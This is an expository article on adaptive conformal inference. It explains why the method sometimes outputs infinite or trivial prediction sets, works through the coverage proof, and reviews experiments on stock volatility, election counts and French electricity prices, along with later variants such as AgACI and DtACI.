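# Infinite and trivial prediction sets in adaptive conformal inference

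## Prediction sets and what long-run coverage promises

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that add a margin of error to a model's predictions. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s. Instead of a single answer, a conformal method outputs a prediction set, which is a group of labels or a range of values meant to contain the correct answer. The user picks a target miscoverage rate α, the share of misses they will accept. With α = 0.1, the set should contain the correct answer nine times in ten.

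The standard methods work with any model, but they assume that the data do not change over time. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) dropped that assumption. Its method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI), makes its sets larger or smaller in response to past misses, and its share of misses approaches α on any sequence of data. However, ACI sometimes achieves this by outputting every possible label. For a real-valued outcome such as a price, that means an interval of infinite length, which always contains the outcome but gives no information about it. Researchers have since proposed several ways to get rid of these trivial sets, with mixed success.

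### From a score to a set

A conformal method needs a score and a threshold. The score s(x, y) is a number for how badly a candidate label y fits the model's prediction for the input x; larger is worse. The threshold q is the largest score a label may have and still enter the set. The prediction set is then

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}.

For a model that forecasts tomorrow's highest temperature, a natural score is the distance between the forecast and the candidate value. If the forecast is 21.0 °C and the threshold is 3.2, a temperature of 23 °C has a score of 2 and is in the set, while 25 °C has a score of 4 and is not. The whole set is the interval from 17.8 to 24.2 °C.

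*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) defines a classifier's score for a label as one minus the probability that the model assigns to it. If the threshold is 0.85, the prediction set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.15. On a sharp photograph, the model might assign 0.80 to "fox squirrel", 0.12 to "grey squirrel" and very little to anything else, so the set holds one label. On a blurred photograph, the top probabilities might be 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, so the set holds three. If the model spreads its probability evenly over twenty labels, each gets 0.05 and the set is empty.

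Once a score is fixed, choosing a prediction set means choosing one number, the threshold. Without this restriction, a classifier with ten labels has 1,024 possible prediction sets, and *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that this number, two to the power of the number of labels, soon becomes too large to search. Raising the threshold can only add labels, so each candidate set contains the ones at lower thresholds. The smallest is the empty set, which always misses. The largest is the full set, which contains every possible label (the whole line, for a real-valued outcome) and therefore always hits. The sets in between are informative, meaning that they are not empty and exclude at least one possible label. A method that moves the threshold can produce either trivial set, the empty one or the full one.

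### Where the threshold comes from

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, takes the threshold from the model's past errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes the steps. The method divides the past data into two parts and fits the model on one of them. It then computes the score of the true label for each of the n cases in the other part, the calibration data. It sorts these scores from smallest to largest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For each new input, it outputs every label whose score is no larger than the threshold.

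Suppose the temperature model has 19 calibration days, with errors in degrees of 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.2 and 4.5. With α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the eighteenth-smallest error is 3.2, the threshold used above.

The set is guaranteed to contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α if the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the data, including the new case, is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes what can come next. If the 19 calibration days and tomorrow are exchangeable, tomorrow's error is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks, ignoring ties. It falls within the threshold if it is among the 18 smallest, which has probability 18/20, or 90%.

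This argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A poor model has large errors, which raise the threshold and widen the sets. Angelopoulos and Bates give the extreme case, in which the scores are pure noise and the sets are random samples of the labels, just large enough to reach the target. Too little data has a similar effect. With eight calibration days, the rule uses the ninth-smallest of eight errors, which does not exist, so the threshold is infinite and the method outputs the full set. That seems right, since eight errors cannot support a 90% guarantee of this kind, so a full set is not always a malfunction.

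The probability in the guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Coverage with any one calibration set may be somewhat higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration cases, it typically lies between 88% and 92%.

Drift is a much bigger problem. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) states the condition that calibration scores must be representative of the scores that occur in use. When conditions change, they no longer are. If a change of season doubles every error of the temperature model, a threshold of 3.2 covers only the errors that used to be 1.6 or less. Those are 11 of the 19 errors, so coverage drops from 90% to about 58%. Gibbs and Candès mention that new legislation and major world events can cause such shifts in markets, and that moving a model to a new environment can also cause a shift.

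Gibbs and Candès also show this failure in forecasts of the daily volatility of share prices. They used a standard financial model, refitted each day on the latest 1,250 trading days, and set the threshold from the scores in the same moving window, with α = 0.1. Despite this updating, coverage over 500-day stretches strayed far from 90% on several stocks, and the sets failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès examined twelve stocks and chose four to display because the method with a fixed α clearly failed on them. The charts therefore show that the failure happens, but not how common it is.

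### Coverage as an average over rounds

In the online setting, cases arrive one at a time. On round t the method receives an input and outputs a set, and only then learns the true label. Write err_t = 1 for a miss and err_t = 0 for a hit. Long-run coverage is the share of rounds on which the set contained the true label, and a method meets its target if the share of misses,

(err_1 + err_2 + … + err_T) / T,

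approaches α as the number of rounds T grows. This is a count of things that have happened, so it makes sense even if there is nothing random about the data. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that a guarantee of this form is the best one can generally hope for when the sequence is arbitrary.

A guarantee that each round has a 90% chance of a hit, given everything seen so far, would be more useful to most users. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) compares this single-round guarantee with long-run coverage. The single-round guarantee requires assumptions about the data. When the cases are independent draws from one distribution and the scores have no ties, split conformal prediction comes close to achieving it, with an expected gap between the actual chance and the target of at most about 6 percentage points by round 100 and half a point by round 10,000. Long-run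 coverage requires no assumptions, but it doesn't restrict when the misses occur. A method with 100 misses in 1,000 rounds is exactly on target even if they all fall in the hundred rounds of a market crash. Neither guarantee implies the other. Split conformal prediction fails to meet the long-run target on some sequences, and Gui and colleagues prove that sufficiently tight long-run control worsens single-round coverage on well-behaved data.

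The same thing happens with averages over people. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% belong to group A and 10% to group B. Prediction sets that always cover the truth for group A have 90% coverage on average, even if they never cover it for group B.

### A rule that makes no use of the data

The long-run average is so undemanding that a method can meet it without using a model or looking at the data. For a target miss rate of 10%, the method can output the full set for nine rounds and the empty set on the tenth, then repeat. It misses exactly once in every ten rounds, because only the empty set can miss, and it always does. After any number of rounds T, the number of misses is less than one away from T/10, so the share of misses is within 1/T of the target. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an adversary.

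*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that puts all the full sets first and all the empty ones last, and notes that alternating them makes the bound hold throughout. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (Liu, Dobriban and Orabona, 2026) gives the rule for any target, which approximates 1 − α by a fraction K/N and spreads K infinite sets as evenly as possible over each cycle of N rounds. The bound of 1/T is tighter than the one Bhatnagar and colleagues quote for ACI. Ranking methods by guaranteed coverage would therefore put the useless rule above ACI, and Liu and colleagues accordingly call coverage on its own "a meaningless metric".

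Uninformative sets can achieve 90% coverage on each round as well as in the long run. The rule achieves only the long-run kind, because its chance of containing the outcome is 100% on nine rounds and zero on the tenth, and anyone counting the rounds can tell which is which. Suppose we instead roll a ten-sided die on every round, and output the empty set if it lands on 1 and the full set otherwise. The chance is now exactly 90% on each round, for any data, but the sets are no more informative. Both kinds of coverage measure how often the set contains the outcome, not how much it rules out.

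### Why set size is the usual measure

Serious methods also produce trivial sets. When the only possible labels are 0 and 1, only sets with a single label are informative. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) observes that the set {0, 1} is always correct and the empty set is always wrong. On a breast cancer dataset, almost 19% of the sets from that paper's conformal method were empty and none contained both labels, so all of the method's coverage came from correct single-label sets. An ordinary Bayesian method on the same data gave fewer uninformative sets and covered the true label in 99% of cases, though it made more errors among its single-label sets.

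Counting the informative sets is useful, but the requirement is very weak. An interval from −100 to 100 °C meets it because it excludes some temperatures. Users can choose a stricter requirement to suit their purpose. For example, *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) allows an analyst to count only the sets that exclude a particular class. For general comparisons, though, researchers mostly use size, meaning the number of labels in the set or the length of the interval. Between two methods with equal coverage, the one with smaller sets rules out more. The temperature interval given earlier is 6.4 degrees long. The alternating rule's intervals have infinite average length on the same problem, and its sets average nine labels on a ten-label classifier.

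Bhatnagar and colleagues pursue the same end less directly, by bounding regret. A method's loss is 1 − α for each unit by which its threshold falls short of the true label's score, and α for each unit by which it overshoots. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed threshold in hindsight. Suppose that scores lie between 0 and D, the true score is D/2 on every round, and α = 0.1. A threshold fixed at D/2 has zero loss. The alternating rule has a loss of 0.05D on each full round and 0.45D on each empty one, an average of 0.09D per round, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Low regret therefore excludes the rule, but it does not guarantee coverage. Liu and colleagues discuss a threshold that is always above the true score, by 1/√t on round t. Its regret per round shrinks to zero, yet it never misses, when it should miss one time in ten.

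Set size is informative only alongside coverage, and Liu and colleagues plot one against the other. A method that always outputs the empty set has the smallest possible size, but the empty set never contains the outcome. Angelopoulos and Bates also warn that the method with the smallest average size is not necessarily the best, because sets should be small for easy inputs and large for hard ones. For real-valued outcomes, a single full set makes the average length infinite, however short the other intervals are, while the median length stays finite as long as fewer than half of the sets are full.

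## How the 2021 algorithm comes to output every label

ACI uses the same scores and calibration data as split conformal prediction, but it replaces the fixed target level α with a level α_t that it updates after every round. Its threshold is the 1 − α_t quantile of the calibration scores, meaning the smallest score at least as large as a share 1 − α_t of them. A lower α_t gives a higher threshold and a larger prediction set.

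Gibbs and Candès move the level by the rule

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where the step size γ is a positive number that the user fixes in advance. A hit raises the level by γα, and a miss lowers it by γ(1 − α). With α = 0.1, one miss cancels nine hits, so the level ends up where it started whenever exactly one round in ten is a miss.

After a shift in the data, some other level may give the miss rate that α used to give. If errors have grown, for example, the method may have to work at a level of 0.04 to miss 10% of the time. For this argument to hold, Gibbs and Candès require the calibration scores to cover the bulk of the new scores.

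That condition can easily fail. It fails for the temperature model with 19 calibration days if, as in the earlier example, a change of season doubles every error. Lowering the level can raise the threshold from 3.2 to 4.5, the largest calibration error and so the largest finite threshold. A doubled error is within 4.5 only if the original was 2.25 or less, as 14 of the 19 were, so this threshold covers only about 74% of days.

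Because the prediction sets keep missing the true label too often, the level keeps falling and eventually drops below 0. The threshold would then have to be a quantile above 100%, which does not exist, so Gibbs and Candès set it to infinity, which gives a set containing every label. When the level is above 1, they set the threshold to minus infinity, which gives the empty set. At a level of exactly 0, the threshold is the largest calibration score.

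### Why the level cannot run away

This convention does more than fill a gap in the definition. The coverage guarantee depends on it, through a lemma that keeps α_t between −γ and 1 + γ on every round, provided that it starts between 0 and 1. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Each update moves the level by either γα or γ(1 − α), so every move is smaller than γ.
2. Suppose the level falls below −γ, and let t + 1 be the first round on which this happens. The level on round t was higher, but by less than γ, so it was already below zero.
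3. The level went down between the two rounds, and only a miss lowers it. Round t was therefore a miss.
4. But the level on round t was negative, so the threshold was infinite and the set contained every possible label. A miss was impossible, which is a contradiction.

The argument uses the full set at step 4, and nothing else in it stops the level from falling. The same reasoning in reverse gives the upper limit. The level could rise above 1 + γ only after a hit at a level already above 1, where the set is empty and always misses.

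The same reasoning gives slightly tighter limits. The lowest reachable level is −γ(1 − α), which results from a miss when the level is zero, and the highest is 1 + γα.

Levels above 1 matter much less in practice. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the level needs 1,801 hits in a row to get from 0.1 to above 1, and a single miss then brings it back below 1. In *Adaptive Conformal Predictions for Time Series*, Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2022) output the model's point prediction instead of the empty set for levels above 1. A point prediction can occasionally be exactly right, so strictly speaking the upper half of the lemma needs an extra assumption under this convention. At the lower end they keep the infinite interval, and they mention that ACI often produces one.

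The guaranteed hit also depends on the code. *A level is not a rank* (2026) audits ten conformal prediction libraries. One of them, MAPIE, a Python library, has an option for returning an infinite bound when the calibration set is too small for the requested level. In the audited version, the code instead caps the required quantile at 100% and returns an interval based on the largest calibration score. For a single prediction, coverage may fall only slightly short of the target. With eight calibration cases and a target of 90%, it is 8/9, or about 89%. Inside ACI, the same cap would remove step 4, because a set at a negative level could miss and the level could then fall without limit.

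### From the level to the miss rate

The coverage guarantee follows by adding up the updates. Over T rounds, the level gains γα on every round and loses γ for each miss:

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses).

Rearranging gives

number of misses − αT = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / γ.

The left side is the number of misses in excess of the target. By the lemma, α_{T+1} is at least −γ and at most 1 + γ, so the difference α_1 − α_{T+1} is no larger in size than max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ. Dividing by T gives the result that Gibbs and Candès call Proposition 4.1:

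|(err_1 + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ) / (γT).

None of these steps uses any property of the data or the model, so the bound holds even if an adversary picks the outcomes. With α_1 = α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound equals 181/T, which puts the miss rate within 3.6 percentage points of the target after 5,000 rounds. With γ = 0.1, it equals 10/T, or 0.2 percentage points after 5,000 rounds.

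Gibbs and Candès argue that the bound is close to the best possible without further assumptions. In their simplified case, one fixed level α* is correct throughout. The average gap then comes from the rounds in which the algorithm's level moves from α_1 to α*, and after many rounds it is about |α_1 − α*|/(γT). Since α* could be anywhere between 0 and 1, the worst case nearly matches the bound.

In the rearranged equation, the level equals α_1 minus γ times the excess misses so far, so the level is below zero, and the set is full, exactly when the excess is greater than α_1/γ. This limit is 20 excess misses for γ = 0.005 and one for γ = 0.1. The misses do not have to be consecutive. With γ = 0.005, a method that has missed 120 times in its first 1,000 rounds is at a level of zero, and if it misses on round 1,001, its set for round 1,002 is full.

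### How long a run of full sets lasts

Two cases show what the step size changes. Both start from α_1 = α = 0.1 with an unbroken run of misses.

With γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. After 22 misses the level is 0.001, and the threshold is still finite. The 23rd miss takes the level to −0.0035. The next seven sets are full, so they are all hits and bring the level back to exactly zero. The threshold is then finite again and equals the largest calibration score.

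With γ = 0.1, each miss lowers the level by 0.09 and each hit raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.1, two misses in a row take the level to 0.01 and then to −0.08. The algorithm then outputs every label for the next eight steps, because each full set counts as a hit and it takes eight hits to bring the level back to 0.

The larger step brings on the full sets after two misses instead of 23, but the two runs have almost the same length. The reason is that an excursion below zero always starts with a miss at a level of zero or more, so its depth is at most γ(1 − α). Every full set is a hit and recovers γα. The number of full sets in one excursion is therefore at most

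γ(1 − α) / (γα) = (1 − α)/α,

rounded up if it is not a whole number. The step size cancels. For α = 0.1 the limit is nine full sets in a row, for α = 0.05 it is 19, and for α = 0.01 it is 99. Users who ask for higher coverage can thus get longer runs of full sets. A larger step size leads to more frequent excursions, as Zaffran and colleagues observe, but not to longer ones.

This limit applies to a single excursion. If the first finite set after an excursion misses the true label, another excursion begins immediately, so full sets can still make up most of the output.

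### Small calibration sets

Gibbs and Candès use the plain quantile of the calibration scores, without the n + 1 correction that split conformal prediction normally applies. Other descriptions of ACI, such as the tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), include the correction. With it, the set is full whenever α_t is below 1/(n + 1), for the same reason as in the earlier example with eight calibration days.

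With the correction, full sets therefore start while the level is still positive. For 1,250 calibration cases the cutoff is 0.0008, so the correction makes almost no difference. For the 19 days of the temperature model the cutoff is 0.05. With γ = 0.005, the level falls below this cutoff after 12 misses in a row, which take it from 0.1 to 0.046, and eight full sets follow. With γ = 0.1, a single miss takes the level from 0.1 to 0.01, and four full sets follow. The limit of (1 − α)/α on the length of an excursion doesn't change, because the level still falls at most γ(1 − α) below the cutoff.

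### When every finite set misses

The share of ACI's sets that are full depends on the rate m at which the other sets miss the true label. Full sets never miss, so the overall miss rate is m times the share of sets that are not full. ACI guarantees that the overall miss rate approaches α in the long run, so the share of sets that are not full approaches α/m and the share that are full approaches 1 − α/m.

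In the temperature example, finite sets miss on at least 5 days in 19, or about 26%. At most 38% of the sets can then be finite, so at least 62% must be full. This assumes that the calibration data never change. If the new, larger errors enter the calibration data, the finite thresholds rise to match them and full sets become rare again.

In a record-breaking sequence, every new score exceeds all earlier ones. Any finite threshold that ACI can choose is at most the largest earlier score, so every set with a finite threshold misses the true label. Here m = 1, and in the long run 90% of the sets are full and 10% are wrong. ACI therefore reaches its coverage target only by outputting full sets, which are uninformative.

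With γ = 0.005, ACI misses the true label on each of the first 23 rounds and then outputs seven full sets, which bring the level to zero. On the next round the threshold is the largest earlier score, the set misses the true label, and the level drops to −0.0045. Nine full sets bring it back to zero, and this ten-round cycle repeats. The cycle is essentially the same as the rule that ignores the data and outputs nine full sets and one empty one, except that ACI's tenth set contains some labels, all of them wrong.

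This can happen even when the scores grow slowly. If the temperature model's error increased by 0.01 degrees each day, a threshold 0.01 degrees above the previous day's error would cover every outcome with an interval only slightly wider than necessary. ACI cannot use that threshold, because the only threshold it can set above the largest past score is infinity.

Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) simulated this case in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction*. They gave ACI 5,283 scores rising in equal steps from 0 to 0.5, with γ = 0.005. Scores in their setting cannot exceed 1, so the full set is an interval of width 2 rather than an infinite one. ACI's threshold jumped back and forth between the maximum and a value just below the current score, and most of its sets were full. The average width was 1.839, close to the 1.85 expected from the calculation above if nine sets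 in ten have width 2 and the rest average about 0.5. Intervals just wide enough to contain every outcome would have averaged 0.5.

The paper's own method, MVP, had an average width of 0.526 on the same scores. MVP divides the possible thresholds into bands and aims for 90% coverage within each band. A method that reaches 90% overall by mixing full sets with sets that miss the true label does not meet this target, because its coverage is 100% at the highest threshold and zero at the others. MVP also picks its thresholds from a fixed grid between 0 and 1 instead of from past scores, so it can choose one just above the highest score so far. The grid requires a known upper limit on the scores.

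Bastani and colleagues constructed the sequence to make the two methods perform differently, so the result shows how badly ACI can do but not how often that happens. They also ran both methods on the volatility of AMD shares from 2000 to 2020, with scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. Overall coverage was similar, with ACI's slightly closer to 90%.

### What the 2021 experiments measured

The AMD data came from the original paper. Gibbs and Candès tested ACI and the fixed-level method on the same twelve stocks and indices. For ACI, they used a starting level of 0.1 and a step size of γ = 0.005. They chose this step size because it kept the level fairly stable while still letting it react to shifts, and they report that larger values also worked. The score was the difference between the realised and forecast volatility, divided by the forecast.

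Gibbs and Candès judged the results by local coverage, the share of hits in a moving window of 500 trading days. ACI did well on all twelve series. On the four in the main text (Nvidia, AMD, BlackBerry and Fannie Mae), its local coverage stayed within the range expected if misses occurred at random with a 10% chance each day. This was true even for Fannie Mae in 2008, where the fixed level failed. When they left the division by the forecast out of the score, however, ACI's local coverage swung much further from 90%.

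In a second experiment, the task was to predict the number of votes for Joe Biden in each of about 3,000 counties in the 2020 US presidential election. The counties arrived in order of time zone, from east to west. Coverage with a fixed level dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while coverage with ACI stayed near 90% throughout.

Gibbs and Candès do not report the size of the sets in either experiment, or how many were infinite. They say that interval length depends on the quality of the model, and they recommend refitting it at each step. An appendix plots α_t over time but does not count the rounds in which it was below zero.

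Local coverage cannot show how informative the sets are. On the record-breaking sequence with γ = 0.005, every window of 500 rounds after the first 30 contains exactly 50 misses, so ACI's local coverage is 90%, a better result than on any of the real stocks. Full sets can also begin without a dramatic drop in the coverage chart. If 70 misses occur in 500 days instead of the expected 50, the level falls from 0.1 to zero, yet coverage over those days is still 86%. The 2021 experiments are good evidence that ACI corrects its miss rate under real shifts, but they don't show how informative its sets were while it did so.

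### The same convention in 2026

Later work has kept the convention. *CAS* (2026), which applies ACI in training language models to use search engines, restates the lemma with an infinite threshold at negative levels. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) extends ACI to labels that arrive several rounds late. It splits the rounds into interleaved sequences, each with its own level, and derives coverage for each from the same range of levels, −γ to 1 + γ.

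Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, state the rule explicitly and call it the "ACI boundary convention". In their version, a level of exactly 0 also gives the full set, and a level of exactly 1 gives the empty set. They repeat the 2021 coverage bound and warn that it can hold even when the convention produces full or empty sets on a share of rounds that does not shrink over time.

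Their own method is for systems that choose one action each round and see only its outcome, such as a website that recommends one article out of many. It keeps a separate level for each action and divides each observed miss by the probability of choosing that action, to make up for the outcomes it did not see. If the system chooses an action 1% of the time, one observed miss counts as 100. With α = 0.1, that miss lowers the action's level by 99.9γ, while each round with a full set raises it by only 0.1γ. An excursion can therefore last up to 999 rounds instead of nine. The small step size in their coverage guarantee makes such excursions less frequent but no shorter, because the drop and the recovery are again both proportional to the step size.

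Qiao and colleagues also prove a limit on how quickly coverage for each action can approach the target. The result applies only to methods whose thresholds stay, on average, within a factor of two of a reference value on at least two thirds of rounds. Without some such restriction it would be false, because coverage under the rule that alternates full and empty sets would approach the target faster than the limit allows.

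## Electricity price forecasts and the choice of step size

Increasing the step size γ tightens ACI's coverage bound but also produces infinite intervals more often. Zaffran and colleagues, three of whom worked at the French power company EDF, studied this trade-off in theory, in simulations and on French electricity prices.

Large steps also make the intervals unstable. Susmann, Chambaz and Josse (2023), in *AdaptiveConformal*, measure this with the path length, which adds up the changes in interval width between consecutive rounds. For 500 independent draws from a normal distribution and a coverage target of 80%, the path length rose significantly with the step size γ, while coverage stayed near 80%. Steps that are too small make the intervals adapt too slowly when the data shift.

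### Putting a length on an infinite interval

Since one infinite interval makes the average length infinite, Zaffran and colleagues use two substitutes for the average length. One is to impute a finite length to infinite intervals. In their simulations, they find the largest forecast error in the test period and cut back every interval that extends further than that from the forecast. If the largest error of a temperature model was 6 °C, an infinite interval around a forecast of 21 °C becomes 15 to 27 °C, with a length of 12 °C. Coverage doesn't change, because no outcome lay outside the shortened interval. But the largest error is known only after the test period, so a user couldn't have had the shorter interval when the forecast was made.

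The other substitute is the median length. Suppose that 94 of 100 intervals have length 6 and the other six are infinite. The median is 6, the same as if none were infinite. With the imputed length of 12, the average is 6.36. A user can't tell from either figure that six of the 100 intervals were infinite and so gave no information.

Which step size is better can also depend on the measure used. Zaffran and colleagues simulated outcomes with autocorrelated noise, meaning that each error resembles the one before, and predicted them with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. When autocorrelation was fairly strong, raising γ above 0.01 reduced the median length but increased the imputed average. They explain that a large step shortens most intervals quickly after a run of hits, but also produces more infinite ones.

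In 500 simulated series with 100 predictions each, the share of infinite intervals with γ = 0.05 was 1.1% when the autocorrelation was weakest and 6.2% when it was strongest. With γ = 0.01, the share was never above 0.06%.

Zaffran and colleagues tested whether the infinite intervals were needed by checking how the smaller step did on the same rounds. In the series with the weakest autocorrelation, γ = 0.05 gave 562 infinite intervals, and γ = 0.01 missed the outcome on only 53 of those rounds. In every setting, the smaller step missed at most about 23% of such rounds, and when it covered the outcome, its interval was almost always finite. However, its coverage fell short of 90% in the series with the strongest autocorrelation.

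### The cost of adapting when nothing changes

On exchangeable data a fixed level already works, so any movement of the level is unnecessary. Zaffran and colleagues calculate what it costs in their Theorem 3.1. Let Q(p) be the score that a share p of all scores do not exceed. The interval at a fixed level α then has length L₀ = 2Q(1 − α). The theorem makes four assumptions:

- α is a rational number.
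- The scores are exchangeable.
- The method knows Q exactly on every round, as if it had an unlimited calibration set.
- Q is bounded and four times continuously differentiable.

For levels below zero, the theorem uses the largest possible score, Q(1), in place of infinity. The average length then converges in the long run, and for small γ its limit is

L₀ + Q″(1 − α) · (γ/2) · α(1 − α),

plus terms of order γ^(3/2).

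The proof treats the level as a random walk that ACI keeps pulling back towards α. If levels below 0 count as 0 and levels above 1 count as 1, the walk has a long-run mean of exactly α and a mean squared distance from α of about (γ/2)α(1 − α). For most distributions, Q curves upwards at 1 − α because larger scores are rarer. Lowering the level therefore lengthens the interval more than raising it by the same amount shortens it, so variation in the level increases the average length even though the average level is α.

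For standard normal errors and α = 0.01, Zaffran and colleagues state that the intervals become 1.59% longer with γ = 0.03 and 3.38% longer with γ = 0.05. But the formula gives 8.9% and 14.8%. With α = 0.1, the target in the rest of their paper, it gives 1.59% and 2.64%, so the 0.01 may be a misprint, although that would not explain the 3.38%. The formula is also unreliable at α = 0.01 because the level is so close to zero. With γ = 0.03, a single miss lowers the level from 0.01 to −0.0197, and the next 66 sets are full.

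Without the assumption that Q is bounded, the average interval length can be infinite. For every positive γ, a long enough run of misses always happens eventually, so the level is at or below zero on a positive share of rounds in the long run. Normal errors have no maximum, so under the original convention their average interval length is infinite for every positive γ. A percentage increase in length is meaningful only if the full set is assigned a finite length.

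How often the level falls to zero depends strongly on γ. With α = 0.1, the formula for the mean squared distance gives a typical deviation of 0.021 for γ = 0.01 and 0.047 for γ = 0.05, so zero is 4.7 typical deviations below the mean in the first case and only 2.1 in the second. This fits the simulations with weak autocorrelation, in which γ = 0.01 gave no infinite intervals and γ = 0.05 gave about 1%.

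### Autocorrelated errors

Adaptation is more useful when errors come in runs. Zaffran and colleagues simulated one series with AR(1) errors, where each error equals φ times the previous one plus fresh noise. They set φ = 0.99, calibrated on the first 500 values and predicted the next 500. With γ = 0, which keeps the level fixed but still updates the calibration set, coverage was 72.6%, and many of the misses were consecutive. Coverage rose to 90% with γ = 0.01 and 92% with γ = 0.05, though some of the adaptive intervals were infinite. The example shows how ACI can help, but a single series is not enough to estimate the average benefit.

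To find the best step size γ, Zaffran and colleagues simulated series of a million values for a range of φ and tried 100 values of γ between 0 and 0.2. A second theorem supports this approach by showing that the average interval length also converges for AR(1) errors, if they are clipped at some large value. With independent errors (φ = 0), γ = 0 gave the shortest average length, and the results for φ = 0.6 were very similar. For larger φ a positive γ was better, and the best value first rose with φ and then fell. Zaffran and colleagues suggest that moderate autocorrelation favours quick adaptation because the useful information soon goes out of date. When the errors stay correlated for longer, adapting quickly matters less and a smaller step produces more stable intervals.

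These optimal values depend on the length assigned to a full set. Here, an infinite interval counted as one that reached the largest value in the series. Among a million independent standard normal values, the largest is about 5 in absolute value, so a full set counted as an interval of length 10, about three times the ordinary interval length of 3.3. For a user who has no use for a full set, that penalty is too small, and the best γ would be smaller. The pattern seems fairly robust, since Zaffran and colleagues found it again when they used the median length.

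### The French price study

In France, a daily auction sets the electricity price for each hour of the following day. Zaffran and colleagues used the 35,064 hourly prices from 2016 to 2019 and predicted those of 2019, with a coverage target of 90%. They fitted a separate random forest for each hour of the day. The inputs were forecast electricity consumption, the day of the week, the 24 prices from the day before, and the 24 prices from a week before. They used a sliding three-year window, fitting the forests on the first half and calibrating on the second half.

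Electricity is hard to store, so prices can jump when demand comes close to the available supply. They reached €800 per megawatt-hour in autumn 2016, compared with an average of about €40 in 2019. Because few such peaks occurred in 2019, intervals at the fixed level covered more than 90% of prices and were wider than necessary. ACI with step sizes γ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05 had correct coverage and the shortest median interval lengths of all the methods tested.

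This is evidence that ACI can shorten intervals on real data, but the study is a weak test for infinite intervals, because where a fixed level covers more often than the target, ACI has to raise its level, moving it away from zero. Zaffran and colleagues plot coverage against median length and do not report how many intervals were infinite. On the one difficult day they show, 25 January 2019, the forecasts were far from the actual prices, but the intervals of almost all the methods still contained the price until about 5 pm.

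Market rules limit how high and low the spot price can go, so a prediction set that contains every possible price is very long but finite. This makes it easier to justify imputing a maximum length here than in the simulations.

### Combining several step sizes

The best γ depends on features of the data that the user does not know, so Zaffran and colleagues looked for a way to avoid choosing it. They first ran ACI with several step sizes and used whichever had produced the shortest intervals so far while reaching the target coverage. The resulting intervals contained the true value too rarely, because a step size that has been lucky in the past is slightly more likely to miss in future.

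Their proposed method, AgACI, averages the intervals instead. It runs one copy of ACI for each step size, then takes one weighted average of the lower ends and another of the upper ends. A copy gets more weight if its past interval ends were closer to the right quantiles of the outcome, as measured by the pinball loss, the same kind of asymmetric loss that Bhatnagar and colleagues use for thresholds.

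A single copy with an infinite interval would make the average infinite, so AgACI replaces each infinite end with a large finite value, which the user sets in advance. Suppose one copy has a weight of 0.7 and an upper end of €60, and another has a weight of 0.3 and an infinite upper end. If the replacement value is €200, the combined upper end is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 200 = €102.

AgACI's intervals are therefore always finite, but they can still be too long to be useful. In the simulations, AgACI looked worse on imputed average length than on median length, as did ACI with γ = 0.05. Zaffran and colleagues attribute this to more frequent uninformative intervals. AgACI does not use the combined interval's misses to adjust any copy's level, so ACI's coverage proof does not apply to it. Zaffran and colleagues leave open whether AgACI's coverage approaches the target on every sequence, although coverage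 was at least 89.8% in their main comparison. On the electricity prices, AgACI covered slightly more than 90%, with intervals a little longer than those of ACI with a well-chosen γ.

Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, proposed a different combination, DtACI, which chooses among the levels of the copies. After each round it finds β_t, the highest level at which the set would have contained the true label. Each copy's loss is the gap between its level and β_t, multiplied by α if the level was below β_t and by 1 − α if it was above. DtACI reduces each copy's weight according to its loss, then gives every copy a small equal share of the total weight so that no copy's weight becomes too small to recover. For the next set, it picks one copy at random, with probability proportional to weight, and uses that copy's level. Unlike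 AgACI, which gives similar importance to all past losses, DtACI gives more to recent ones, which should help it react to an abrupt shift.

DtACI still gives a full set whenever it picks a copy whose level is at or below zero. Its loss barely penalizes this, because it measures distance between levels rather than interval length. If one copy has a level of 0.001 and another −0.001, and both sets contain the outcome, then with α = 0.1 the second copy's loss is larger by only 0.1 × 0.002 = 0.0002, even though its interval is infinite and the first copy's is finite. In AgACI the pinball loss is in the units of the outcome, so a copy with infinite intervals loses more weight if the finite value that replaces infinity is larger.

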